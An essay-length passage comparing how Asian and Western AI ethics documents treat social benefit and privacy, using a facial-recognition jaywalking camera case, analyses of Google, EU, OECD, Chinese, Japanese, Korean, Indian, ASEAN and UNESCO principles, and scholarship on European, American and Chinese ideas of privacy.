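# Social Benefit, Privacy and Community in AI Ethics: How Asian and Western Societies Differ

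## What does it mean to ask whether social benefit is universal?

AI ethics principles are short public statements by governments, companies or international bodies of the values that artificial intelligence should serve. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped the statements then in circulation and found that they converged on five ideas: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not doing harm), responsibility, and privacy. Many also call for AI to benefit society. It is much less clear whether people in different countries mean the same thing by "benefit" and "privacy", and whether they would give up the same amount of one for the other. Writers on the subject often contrast Asia, where the community supposedly comes first, with the West, where the individual does. That contrast may be partly right, but nobody can test it without knowing what it means for societies to differ over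 such a value, which is easier to show with a single case than with a definition.

Suppose that a city with too many road deaths plans to put cameras at its busiest crossings. Facial recognition software would compare the face of anyone who walks or drives through a red light with police records, and the city would send that person a fine. A nurse in an emergency department supports the plan, while a resident who sells fruit beside one of the crossings opposes it. Both would happily sign a statement that AI should benefit society and respect privacy.

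Several Chinese cities tried something close to this in 2017. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) described the system in Jinan, which took four photographs and a 15-second video of people crossing against the rules and showed their faces on large screens at the junction. Once officers had verified a case, the police would publish the offender's headshot, name, age, place of household registration and part of the identity number on the screens, in newspapers and online. Offenders were fined 20 yuan or had to work as a crossing guard for a time. It is uncertain how much of the work the software did. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, a review of social science research, attributed the jaywalker billboards to people sifting through photographs by hand. Li, in *Shenzhen police can now identify drivers using facial recognition surveillance cameras*, reported that traffic cameras in Shenzhen,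 where the first of these trials took place, had later begun to capture drivers' faces for the police to identify.

### Meaning, weight and authority

Social benefit is the good of a society, or of humanity, as a goal for AI. Official documents also call it beneficence, the common good, the public good or well-being. Privacy is a claim to limit what others know about or do with the life and information of a person or group. The nurse and the stallholder could accept both definitions and still disagree about the crossing on at least three points.

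They may mean different things by the same words. The nurse thinks privacy applies to homes, letters and medical files, and does not see how a face visible to everyone on the pavement could be private. For the stallholder, privacy includes being able to cross town without anybody compiling a record of it. A user of the Chinese microblogging site Weibo made the stallholder's point in 2017, reminding supporters of the cameras that a system able to recognise offenders can also recognise people who have broken no rule. The two may also differ over what "social benefit" includes. The nurse measures it in deaths, while the stallholder would also count the life of the street, including the people who make a living there without a proper permit.

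Asking what privacy means also involves asking whose privacy it is. Royer (2020), in *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI*, recalls the fitness trackers that American soldiers wore on secret bases. The devices protected each wearer's data, but Strava published maps of all its users' exercise combined, and the soldiers' jogging routes revealed the bases. Someone who thinks of privacy only as a person's control over their own data would not have foreseen this problem. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts across ten countries and heard privacy described as something that families and communities negotiate together. One expert objected that privacy laws recognise only the individual. A sample of 14 people, recruited partly for convenience, cannot show how common this view is anywhere, but it does show that some experts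 understand privacy this way.

Even if the nurse and the stallholder agree that the cameras take something private from everyone who crosses the road, and both want fewer deaths, they may weigh the two differently. They would then disagree about whether preventing deaths justifies the loss of privacy. One Weibo user put the nurse's side bluntly in a popular comment: "It's keeping you from dying, but you think it's violating your privacy?" Changing the numbers can show whether a disagreement is of this kind. If the stallholder would accept cameras that saved fifty lives a year but not cameras that saved one, she is weighing privacy against lives. If she would reject them however many lives they saved, then either she gives privacy a weight that nothing on the other side can match, as people do with some rights, or she is objecting to something else.

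Engineers have to set the weight given to privacy explicitly. Royer describes differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can change the result of an analysis, often by mixing random answers into the data. This protection makes the results less accurate unless the engineers collect more data to compensate, and somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

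A city can sometimes reduce the loss of privacy instead of arguing about whether it is justified. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) allowed six cities to try automatic speed cameras, also to prevent road deaths, and prohibited facial recognition in them. The notice sent to a speeding driver's household shows the number plate and the rear of the car, but not the rear window. If a photograph leads to no notice, the city must destroy it within five business days. IEEE Spectrum describes a commercial system, Stop for Kids, that blurs every face in the scene and identifies vehicles by their plates alone. A nurse and a stallholder who weigh privacy quite differently could both accept that. But a camera that identifies only number plates cannot identify pedestrians, so it would have been little use to officials in Jinan, who wanted to stop people walking into traffic.

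Differences over authority are the easiest of these to miss, because people tend to argue about them in terms of benefit and privacy. Li Xiandong, a law professor in Beijing, asked what legal basis there was for exposing offenders' personal information on Jinan's screens, though he did not dispute that the screens might save lives. The California law addresses that kind of question in detail. Before a city starts using speed cameras, its governing body must publish a use policy at least 30 days before adopting it, approve a report on the likely effects on civil liberties, and consult local groups concerned with privacy, racial equity and economic justice. A city council cannot vote to use facial recognition in its speed cameras, because the state legislature has taken that decision away from cities.

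A street stallholder in Hanoi has a particular reason to care who decides what the city's AI cameras are used for. The Straits Times' *Hanoi uses AI cameras to spot offenders* (2026) reports that police switched on a network of 1,837 cameras in December 2025 and credit it with easing congestion and improving compliance with traffic law. By the middle of January they were also using it against littering and illegal street vending, under rules issued the day before. A stallholder might accept the cameras for traffic but reject them for vending, while agreeing with the police about how much road safety and privacy matter. The same thing happens with less conspicuous systems. Jacobs, in *License plate cameras are scanning 20 billion vehicles a month*, reports that officials in Dayton, Ohio, suspended their plate readers after discovering that outside agencies had searched the city's data thousands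 of times for immigration-related purposes. Residents who had been content for their own police to hold the data had no reason to accept these searches.

### How one word hides the difference

The statement that the nurse and the stallholder sign leaves all of this out, and the statements that governments and companies sign seem to do much the same. Jobin and colleagues found that writers converged on five principles but disagreed about how to interpret them, why they matter, which issues and actors they concern, and how to put them into practice. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) compares the principles of a Chinese national committee on AI governance with those of the European Union's expert group on AI, and pairs "Respect privacy" with "Privacy and data governance". The phrases are similar, but a city engineer couldn't learn from either one whether a face at a crossing falls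 under the principle, how many deaths would outweigh it, or whether the police may decide.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks whether such shared terms work as "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. He gives the example of two people who both want fair AI, though one thinks only of unbiased procedures and the other also of who gains and loses. Brent Mittelstadt is harsher in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He calls words like "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, meaning that people interpret them according to their own political and philosophical beliefs and no definition will end the argument. He objects that developers are left to interpret these words as they see fit. In the camera case, a programmer would choose how close a match must be before the system names someone, and how long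 the pictures stay on the server.

Vague words can still be useful. A committee that had to settle the disagreement between the nurse and the stallholder before publishing anything might never publish. A shared term at least gives people on both sides something to appeal to, though it isn't evidence that they have resolved their disagreement.

### From two people to two societies

The nurse and the stallholder live in the same city, but their differences could arise in any city. The claim about Asia and the West is that such differences follow a regional pattern, and the usual explanation is individualism and collectivism. Individualism is the degree to which people put their personal goals and choices first, and collectivism is the degree to which they put their group's goals and duties first. A society described as collectivist still contains plenty of people who are not collectivist. Psychologists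 usually measure both with questionnaires.

Collectivists will not necessarily favour the cameras, because the group that a person puts first may be a family rather than a city or a state. Hagerty and Rubinov suggest that someone who grew up in China is more likely than an American to think of privacy as belonging to the family. Such a family might strongly object to a son's face, name and place of registration appearing on a screen at the crossing. Someone who cares mostly about her own goals might welcome the cameras if they make her walk to work safer.

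### Fact, ethics and practice

People who say that "privacy is different in China" may be reporting what Chinese people think, defending what Chinese institutions do, or advising a company on how to build its product for China. Each of these claims needs separate support.

Whether societies value social benefit differently is a question of fact, which researchers can investigate with surveys, experiments and close reading of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026) defines a strong version of the claim that they differ, descriptive moral relativism, as the view that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements are much more significant than whatever they agree on. Finding a difference between two countries falls well short of showing that. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, adds that societies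 may hold the same basic values but apply them differently because their conditions differ. A city where two hundred pedestrians die each year and a city where three die could weigh life and privacy identically and still reach opposite decisions about the cameras. Relativists reply, as Wong notes, that conditions cannot explain every case, and they point to disputes over eating animals or the moral status of the foetus. For any particular finding about privacy, though, the first question is whether the two populations faced the same problem.

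The defence is an ethical claim. Moral relativism here means the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a society or moral framework, so "the cameras are wrong" could be true in one city and false in another without anyone being mistaken. Surveys cannot establish this. People in two countries may disagree because one side is wrong, or because both are, and philosophers disagree about whether deep disagreement supports relativism at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers reject the popular idea that relativism implies tolerance, and it treats the demand that societies leave one another alone as a further moral claim.

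The advice to the company concerns what to do, which is a question of value alignment, or making an AI system act in accordance with human values. This requires choosing whose values to use and how to combine them. A chatbot might have users in Shenzhen and San Francisco, and a city official in each place might ask it whether to install the cameras. Its developers could have it follow local law, give every user the same recommendation, or set out the considerations without making a recommendation. They could not choose between these policies using only data on what people in both cities think, even if the data were perfect. A developer who is sure that relativism is false could still prefer local law, for the sake of peace or to keep the company in business. A committed relativist would still have to decide whose standards count when an official in one city asks about cameras in the other.

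### Which societies, and what the labels hide

Most of the evidence comes from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore in Asia, and from the United States, Germany, the European Union and Australia in the West. Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam, which together have several hundred million people, appear far less often. In 2019, Hagerty and Rubinov reviewed more than 800 academic works in over a dozen languages and found little systematic research on the social effects of AI anywhere, and a bias toward American perspectives in the existing analysis. Researchers have done a good deal since then, but coverage is still uneven.

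"Asia" is an especially loose label. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), which sorts AI principles by continent, puts Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the same group as Japan, India and China. This is geographically correct, but an average over that group would not describe any tradition its members share. "The West" also varies internally. Hagerty and Rubinov observe that an American in the Netherlands is likely to notice families eating dinner behind uncurtained windows. They also observe that where Americans discuss "privacy", Europeans discuss "data protection", the legal rules on how organisations may handle personal data, whether or not the data are private. One expert in the study by Oguine and colleagues illustrated the collective idea of privacy with the extended family in Māori culture, which is a culture of New Zealand, a country most people would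 count as Western.

The countries on the list also differ in more than culture. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* notes that China and the European Union have very different political systems as well as different heritages, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference is responsible. Japan, South Korea and India are useful comparisons because they are Asian societies with elected governments. Economic constraints can also be mistaken for cultural differences. Hagerty and Rubinov retell the story of a doctor in California who asked an anthropologist what beliefs kept a Mexican immigrant from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic. The father drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work.

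People within each country also disagree, which a national average conceals. At a council meeting in Troy, New York, residents criticized their mayor over 26 number-plate cameras, and she replied that their phones tracked them more closely. San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, and Chiu's *San Francisco's facial recognition ban sparks debate in China* reports that the news reminded some people in China of their own run-ins with AI cameras.

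## What do AI principles in Asia and the West mean by social benefit?

Fewer than half of the early statements of AI principles mention doing good. Jobin and colleagues, who identified the five ideas that most statements share, sorted the contents of 84 documents under eleven principles. Privacy appears in 47 documents, beneficence, or doing good, in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, and solidarity in only six. Whether the count for beneficence means that about half the field agrees on social benefit depends on what the researchers counted as a mention.

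One researcher read the documents and labelled every relevant passage by hand, producing 3,457 labels. Two researchers then grouped the labels that concerned ethical principles, about a third of the total, into families of related words. The beneficence family includes "benefits", "well-being", "peace", "social good" and "common good". Deutsche Telekom wrote about the benefits of AI for its customers, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote about peace and happiness, so each adds one to the beneficence count.

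Comparing 84 documents requires some grouping of this kind, and Jobin and colleagues are open about how much it covers. They report that writers often promise good but rarely define it. The beneficiaries range from customers to "as many people as possible" and, in one Canadian text, "all sentient creatures". The 41 documents therefore use related words but don't necessarily share a goal. An automated search can merge even more ideas. If a program files "common good", "dignity" and "freedom" under a single topic called "humanity", a text that puts the community first and a text that puts the individual first will get the same score.

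The six documents that discuss solidarity are slight evidence against the idea that Asian writers speak for the community and Western ones for the individual. Only one is Asian, a South Korean government plan that calls for a strong social safety net. The other five come from a Finnish ministry, two European Union advisory groups, an international federation of unions and a network called Women Leading in AI. One of the EU groups warned that data practices focused on individuals may undermine solidarity in favour of "radical individualism".

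Six documents are too few to establish a pattern, though, and the whole sample of 84 is lopsided. The United States and the United Kingdom account for 34 documents, Japan for four, India, Singapore and South Korea for one each, and China for none. The researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and they stopped searching on 23 April 2019, a month before a group of Chinese institutions published the Beijing AI Principles. Finding out what Asian and Western writers mean by social benefit requires reading the texts themselves.

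### Google, the European Union and the OECD

Google put "Be socially beneficial" first among the seven objectives it announced in 2018. The company promised to consider a broad range of social and economic factors, and to proceed where "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". Suppose that the cameras at the crossing would save forty lives but deprive the stallholder of her livelihood. They could easily pass this test, because Google compares total benefits with total risks and does not require that each person be better off. "Substantially" implies a wide margin, but Google gave no figure. Google would also make this judgment itself, since it promised to proceed where "we believe" that the benefits are large enough.

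In the 2018 text, Google promised to respect "cultural, social, and legal norms in the countries where we operate" in a sentence about making accurate information available. The clause might affect which search results the company shows in Jakarta, but it does not make the benefit of a product depend on what Indonesians value. Google acknowledged under a separate objective that the distinction between fair and unfair bias differs across cultures.

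Google also ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and any technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These bans applied regardless of how benefits compared with risks, so a weapon remained forbidden even if Google thought it would do more good than harm. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes the surveillance ban as covering AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, but the original wording was narrower. Google could still have built surveillance tools that stayed within international norms as Google interpreted them.

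Google replaced these principles in February 2025. The current version, *AI Principles*, keeps the comparison of benefits and risks almost word for word but moves it under the heading "Bold innovation". It drops the heading about social benefit, the clause on local norms and the list of forbidden applications, and now mostly describes what Google hopes to achieve. International law and human rights are now listed with user goals and social responsibility as things Google's oversight should "align with". In *Responsible AI*, a post explaining the change, Google referred to a global competition for AI leadership. It wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should create AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

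An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Orgalim, a federation of European technology industries, lists the principles behind them as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The list doesn't include doing good, but the group concluded from fairness and the prevention of harm that developers should treat the broader society, "other sentient beings" and the environment as stakeholders. In the same passage, which PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being* reproduces, the group added that AI should ideally benefit all human beings, "including future generations".

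The European group takes a very broad view of community. It asks developers to consider animals and people who do not exist yet, who cannot object or consent to surveillance. It would be hard to explain on purely individualist grounds why they count. The draft that the European Commission published in December 2018 had already given its aim as benefiting "both individuals and the common good".

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It defines benefit as good outcomes "for people and the planet", such as greater human capabilities, less inequality and protection of the natural environment. A second principle covers human rights and democratic values, including individual autonomy, privacy and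 data protection. The member governments wrote that the principles are complementary and that readers should consider them as a whole. They did not rank these two, which leaves open what a city should do when the principles conflict.

The OECD text is only partly Western, since Japan and South Korea are OECD members and share responsibility for it. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Indonesia, welcomed a set of AI principles based on it. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and again in May 2024, when it added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability and new language on misinformation. The revised text still describes benefit in terms of people and the planet.

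### The Chinese texts

The first Chinese statement of AI principles to attract wide attention came out in May 2019. According to CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued it with two universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) notes that China's State Council neither wrote nor endorsed the document, although the science ministry backs the academy and very likely approved the text.

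The first research and development principle in the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* is "Do Good". Under it, AI should promote the progress of society and civilisation and benefit "all mankind and the environment". Under the next principle, AI should serve the "overall interests of mankind", and developers should sufficiently respect human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". "Overall interests" resembles Google's "overall likely benefits" and raises the same problem of who loses when the total benefit rises. The list of things to respect is close to what the OECD text contains. The law firm CMS also thought the principles were consistent with those of Western companies and governments.

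A national committee of experts on AI governance followed in June 2019 with eight principles, the first of which is "Harmony and friendliness". In the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), the passage calls for "human-machine harmony", meaning that people and AI systems should get along. It may not refer to Confucian social harmony, since it does not call for deference to the community. Zeng Yi, who directed the Beijing academy, used the word differently. In Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), he hopes that organisations, institutions and countries will cooperate "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis".

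The committee stated that the purpose of AI is "the common well-being of humanity", on the premise of "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights". Societal security and human rights can conflict, as they do at the crossing, and the committee did not rank them. Its privacy principle is more definite, requiring that AI development protect "the individual's right to know and right to choose" and that the collection, storage and use of personal information be limited. The principle refers only to the individual and not to the family or the nation, although some of the experts whom Oguine and colleagues interviewed would have wanted it to include the family.

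In September 2021 the same committee published a longer set of ethical norms, which does seem to put the community first. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) translates the key phrase of Article 3 as "the priority of public interests". CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) has "giving priority to the public interest". Both translations use the word "priority", and nothing in the European, OECD or Google texts corresponds to it. The same article also requires respect for human rights and compliance with national and regional ethics.

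The norms are less clear about what the public interest has priority over. The committee did not name a competing interest or describe a test, and private commercial interest is as natural a reading as individual privacy. The norms also use firm language to protect the individual. Under Article 3 itself, people may refuse AI services, withdraw from them at any time and suspend the system. Article 7 forbids the improper use of power to infringe people's legal rights and lists privacy, freedom and dignity among its protections. The article is in the chapter on management, which the norms define to include making and carrying out policies and laws, so at least on paper it applies to officials. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, nevertheless classifies the norms as applying mainly to the private sector. It also lists them as "proposed", although their last article puts them into effect from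 the day of publication.

A police official in Jinan could defend the screens at the crossing by citing the priority of public interests, and a pedestrian whose face and name appeared there could object by citing Article 7. If both readings are fair, the norms do not settle the dispute, and we cannot safely infer from the phrase in Article 3 how the committee would have decided it.

### Japan, South Korea, India, ASEAN and UNESCO

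Japan's government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, a few months before China's committee published its own. The document's basic values are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The first of its seven principles is that the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental human rights that the constitution and international standards guarantee. Others cover privacy, fair competition and innovation. The government hoped to achieve "Society 5.0", its name for a future in which data and AI help the economy grow and help address problems such as an ageing population.

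South Korea's national ethics standards of December 2020 emphasize the community more. They rest on three principles: human dignity, the common good of society, and the fitness of technology for its purpose. Their ten requirements include privacy, the public good and solidarity. The standards are a reasonable place to look for a distinctively East Asian concern with the community, although they put human dignity first. They also explain the common good as the well-being and happiness of as many people as possible, which sounds closer to English utilitarianism than to Confucianism.

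In 2021, the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog published AI principles that drew on the country's constitution and included privacy, equality and the reinforcement of positive human values. India's electronics ministry published governance guidelines in November 2025 with seven principles, which it calls sutras, including putting people first and preferring innovation to restraint. This shift from listing protections toward arguing for building things somewhat resembles the one Google made in 2025.

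The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wrote its voluntary 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics mainly for companies. The guide includes a principle of human-centricity, and ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI in 2025. ASEAN's members include a one-party state, an absolute monarchy and several electoral democracies. A text they could all accept was unlikely to include much about when the state may override the individual.

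UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, intended its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for the whole world. Its 193 member states, including China, adopted the text in November 2021. The United States, which had issued more of the documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey than any other country, was not a member at the time. The Recommendation sets human rights and dignity beside the more communal value of living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, and describes each person as belonging to a greater whole. Unlike most of the other texts, it also names uses of AI that no benefit can justify, and states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. However, the member states did not define mass surveillance precisely, so a government could adopt the Recommendation and still regard its street cameras as ordinary policing.

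The table compares these texts. Few of them specify who judges social benefit, so the last column records whose judgement each text relies on in practice.

| Text | Who benefits | What the benefit is | What limits it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Society as a whole | Total benefits well above foreseeable risks | Four forbidden kinds of application | Google |
| Google, 2025 | People everywhere | Economic progress, better lives, scientific breakthroughs | Oversight that should align with human rights and international law | Google |
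| EU expert group, 2019 | All human beings, future generations, other sentient beings | Social and environmental well-being | Autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness | Developers and operators, whose decisions people can contest |
| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | People and the planet | Greater capabilities, less inequality, a protected environment | Human rights, democratic values, privacy | Governments and the organisations that build or run AI |
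| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | All mankind and the environment | Progress of society and civilisation | Privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, rights | Researchers and developers |
| China's governance principles, 2019 | Humanity | Common well-being, human-machine harmony | Societal security, human rights | Developers and users; each country for its own governance |
| China's ethical norms, 2021 | Humankind and the public | Better livelihoods, happiness, sustainable development | Legal rights, including privacy; national and regional ethics | Managers, including officials; the committee explains the norms |
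| Japan, 2019 | People in a future "Society 5.0" | Growth and solutions to social problems | Constitutional and international human rights | Government, developers and operators |
| South Korea, 2020 | As many people as possible | Well-being and happiness | Human dignity and rights | All members of society, voluntarily |
| India, 2025 | People first, and the wider economy | Innovation and inclusive growth | Fairness, safety, accountability | Government bodies and sector regulators |
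| ASEAN, 2024 | Users and society | Human well-being | Fairness, privacy, safety | Companies, voluntarily |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Humanity and the environment | Peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Human rights; no social scoring or mass surveillance | Member states |

The Asian and Western texts are hard to tell apart by the second and third columns of the table alone. Texts in both groups mention humanity, well-being and the environment. The limits are also similar, since almost every text names human rights or privacy.

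### Confucius and the Enlightenment

Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne, who wrote *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, would call this similarity superficial. They trace China's 2019 governance principles and the European guidelines to different heritages. Confucian thought, as they describe it, favours rule for the people by a capable and virtuous elite, so Chinese writers describe a good society and encourage developers to move toward it. European writers inherit the Enlightenment's concern with the individual and remember the totalitarian states of the twentieth century, so they set limits to protect people from specific harms.

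The evidence for this is mostly in the wording. The European group requires AI to be fair, whereas the Chinese committee wants to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The European group also requires transparent processes, while the Chinese committee asks for transparency to improve continuously. On fairness, the European group names gender, ethnicity and disability, while the Chinese committee writes about upgrading industries, narrowing regional disparities and preventing data monopolies.

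Some of this evidence depends on the choice of translation, and a contrast between two civilisations shouldn't rest on that. The phrase "as much as possible" appears in the English version on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website but not in DigiChina's, where the committee calls for eliminating bias and discrimination. The Academy's version also omits "common" from "common well-being", a word that would have helped Fung and Etienne's argument.

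Both translations preserve the contrast between improving and requiring, at least for transparency, and the Chinese committee says more about industries and regions. But it also calls for equal opportunity and help for disadvantaged groups. The OECD asks people to "proactively engage" in pursuing good outcomes and devotes half of its Recommendation to investment, skills and other national policies. Its members, most of them clear heirs to the Enlightenment, were promoting AI as well as restraining it.

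Google's revision seems to me the hardest case for the theory to explain. In 2018 the company published principles that included prohibitions of the kind Fung and Etienne associate with Europe. Its 2025 principles are about bold innovation and collaborative progress, and have no list of prohibitions. Confucian heritage can't explain that change. Google said the technology had spread and countries were competing for leadership. Reasons like these could influence a Chinese or Indian committee just as easily.

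If heritage were the main cause, the AI principles of other countries with a Confucian past should also resemble China's. South Korea's, which include requirements of public good and solidarity, give the theory some support, but Japan's give it much less. Fung and Etienne treat Japan as an exception because the Japanese share much of the tradition but have relatively little trust in their government. India has no significant Confucian tradition, and its ministry prefers innovation to restraint more openly than China's committee does.

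Confucian influence in China has also been less continuous than the argument requires. Fung and Etienne recount how the May Fourth Movement of 1919 rejected Confucian values in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy", and how Chinese leaders revived the ideal of a harmonious society much later. When a committee under those leaders puts "harmony" at the top of a list, it may be drawing on an old philosophy, recent government language, or both. A Chinese industry alliance's draft pledge, which appears in DigiChina's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline ‘Joint Pledge’*, instead begins with an article upholding "basic rights such as human freedom and dignity", and enhancing well-being comes second.

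Fung and Etienne concede much of this. They describe the two lists as complementary, recommend that countries adopt them together, and conclude that their values are "universal in their core". They also stress that AI researchers in China, Europe and the United States learn from the same curriculum and publish in the same places. Their claim is best read as one about emphasis, and it is plausible when read that way. The texts alone cannot show that heritage produced the emphasis, because their writers also had more immediate reasons for what they wrote.

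### What the authors wanted

The European expert group was unusually frank in its 2018 draft, which proposed using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI" that would allow Europe to position itself as a leader. The group expected ethical AI to spread faster because users would trust it. China's committee presented its 2021 norms as a way to carry out the national AI development plan, and its 2019 principles begin with the healthy development of AI. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had an obvious interest in principles that foreign customers and regulators would recognise. Zeng told Xinhua that the Beijing principles reflected a willingness to hold a dialogue with international society. People writing partly for foreign readers tend to use words those readers already accept, which could account for some of the overlap between the lists.

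This weakens a universalist reading of the principles as well as a cultural one. If the Beijing principles list privacy, freedom and autonomy partly to join an international conversation, that is weak evidence that people in China give these values the same weight as people in Germany do. The European passage about future generations likewise records what an expert group was willing to publish after a consultation, and the public may not agree with it. TechNode complained that the Beijing principles, like others before them, consisted of "fluffy, feel-good utterances" and did too little about actual uses of AI.

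The differences hardest to explain away are in how much weight the public interest gets and who has the authority to judge what serves it. China's committee explicitly gave priority to the public interest, and it did so in a document for domestic use, where it had less reason to please foreigners. Weighing total benefits against total risks, as Google proposed in 2018, could lead to the same decision about a particular camera, but Google at least listed some things that benefits could not justify. On authority, the OECD ties AI to democratic values, whereas China's 2019 principles call for international cooperation "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". Outsiders could cite the OECD's wording to criticise a government that installs cameras without consulting anyone, and that government could cite China's wording in reply. Google has sometimes sounded closer to China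 on this point, as when it wrote in *Responsible Development of AI* that it is "up to countries and societies" to choose how to harness the benefits of AI.

Fung and Etienne argue that the difference over privacy lies in the same place. The Chinese guidelines, they say, protect personal data only from companies and other third parties, while the European ones also protect it from the state. Article 7 of the 2021 norms, published after they wrote, complicates this because it forbids officials as well as companies to misuse their power. CSET observes, however, that the norms do not specify any means of enforcement or any punishment for violations. A pedestrian in Jinan who wanted the police to take her face off the screen could cite Article 7, but she would need some other law to compel them. The OECD's Recommendation is not legally binding either.

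## Does privacy mean the same thing in Asia and the West?

In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, Whitman (2004) traced a difference between European and American ideas of privacy through French, German and American law. If he is right, there is no single Western idea of privacy to compare with an Asian one. A lawyer from Paris and a lawyer from Texas could both object to the screens that Jinan put up at its crossings, but for different reasons. The Parisian would probably mind most that the police showed a pedestrian's face and name to a crowd, and the Texan that the police were identifying her at all.

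### Dignity and liberty

Whitman starts from a weakness in the usual argument for privacy. Defenders of privacy describe an intrusion, expect readers to find it horrible, and conclude that everyone has a right against it. This only works if people everywhere are horrified by the same things, but reactions differ between countries. Germans sunbathe naked in city parks but think it rude of an American host to ask what they earn. Americans let merchants see the credit history of customers who have never missed a payment, which makes some Europeans visibly angry. Governments in continental Europe claim the power to reject the name parents choose for a baby, which would astonish Americans.

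Whitman thinks privacy is an aspect of dignity in continental Europe and of liberty in the United States. In continental Europe, it gives people control over how others see them. It includes rights to one's image, name and reputation, and the right to control what information about oneself gets out, which Germans call informational self-determination. The main threat is the press. In the United States, privacy is chiefly freedom from intrusion by the state, above all in one's own home. One study Whitman cites found that the French and German authorities tapped telephones at ten to thirty times the American rate, although he also cites a scholar who doubted that such figures prove anything.

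Whitman dates Europeans' concern with dignity to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when only people of high rank could defend their honour in court, although Europeans often explain it as a reaction to Nazism. Legal protection of honour then spread slowly to everyone else, partly under fascist governments, which promised equal honour to every member of the nation. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne trace European caution to the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarian states, but part of Europeans' concern with privacy may come from an older worry about rank and losing face.

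Whitman stresses that the contrast is relative, since Americans have some protection against the press and Europeans have a good deal against the state. He also covers American law only in outline. His distinction still explains why the nurse at the crossing found it hard to see what privacy a pedestrian could lose. People who model privacy on the home tend to think that a person gives up most of it by walking out into the street.

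### Two Chinese words

Mandarin has two words for privacy that differ only slightly in tone. *Yīnsī* means a shameful secret, and *yǐnsī* means a personal matter that someone does not want to disclose. *China's Pragmatic Privacy Law beyond APEC* (2021) recounts the legal scholar Guobin Zhu's complaint that Chinese legal writers of the 1980s and early 1990s did not know how to tell the two apart. Because of this confusion, asking for privacy could sound like admitting to a shameful secret. Decoding China's *Right to privacy* notes that under Mao, keeping things private was itself suspicious.

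The second meaning became more common after the 1980s, as China opened to foreign trade, foreign ideas and the internet, but changes within China also mattered. *China's Pragmatic Privacy Law beyond APEC* describes the fieldwork of the anthropologist Yan, who lived in a village from 1971 to 1979 and kept returning until 1999. He found that as privatisation developed there, people became more aware of their individual rights and wanted more space and privacy within their families. When Chinese philosophers began to write about privacy and computers, they combined this claim to individual privacy with an older concern for the family and the state, and mostly defended privacy as a means to other goods.

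Wang (2024), in *Contextualizing Personal Information*, finds counterparts to privacy in China as early as the period of the clans, including an idea of private virtue, so privacy did not arrive there with foreign trade. *Love-Letters and Privacy in Modern China* compares the letters that the writer Lu Xun and his partner Xu Guangping exchanged with the version they edited for readers, and uses the differences to work out what privacy meant to them in the early twentieth century.

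The older meaning has not disappeared either. In *Privacy in China*, Ollier-Malaterre (2023) reports on in-depth interviews she conducted in Chengdu, Shanghai and Beijing in 2019. Her interviewees ranged from unconcerned to very worried, much as people do elsewhere, but most understood privacy as hiding something shameful. They wanted to hide purchases of medicine, underwear, sex products and weapons from relatives, colleagues and supervisors. They also hid their earnings from these people, partly to avoid losing face and partly to spare less successful people from losing it. None of them seemed to think of privacy as protection from the government.

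The interviewees' silence about the government is weaker evidence than the rest. In an earlier paper, *Privacy, Face, and Social Respectability in a Digital China* (2021), Ollier-Malaterre acknowledges that the country she comes from affects what Chinese people tell her, and one would expect them to be most careful when talking about the government.

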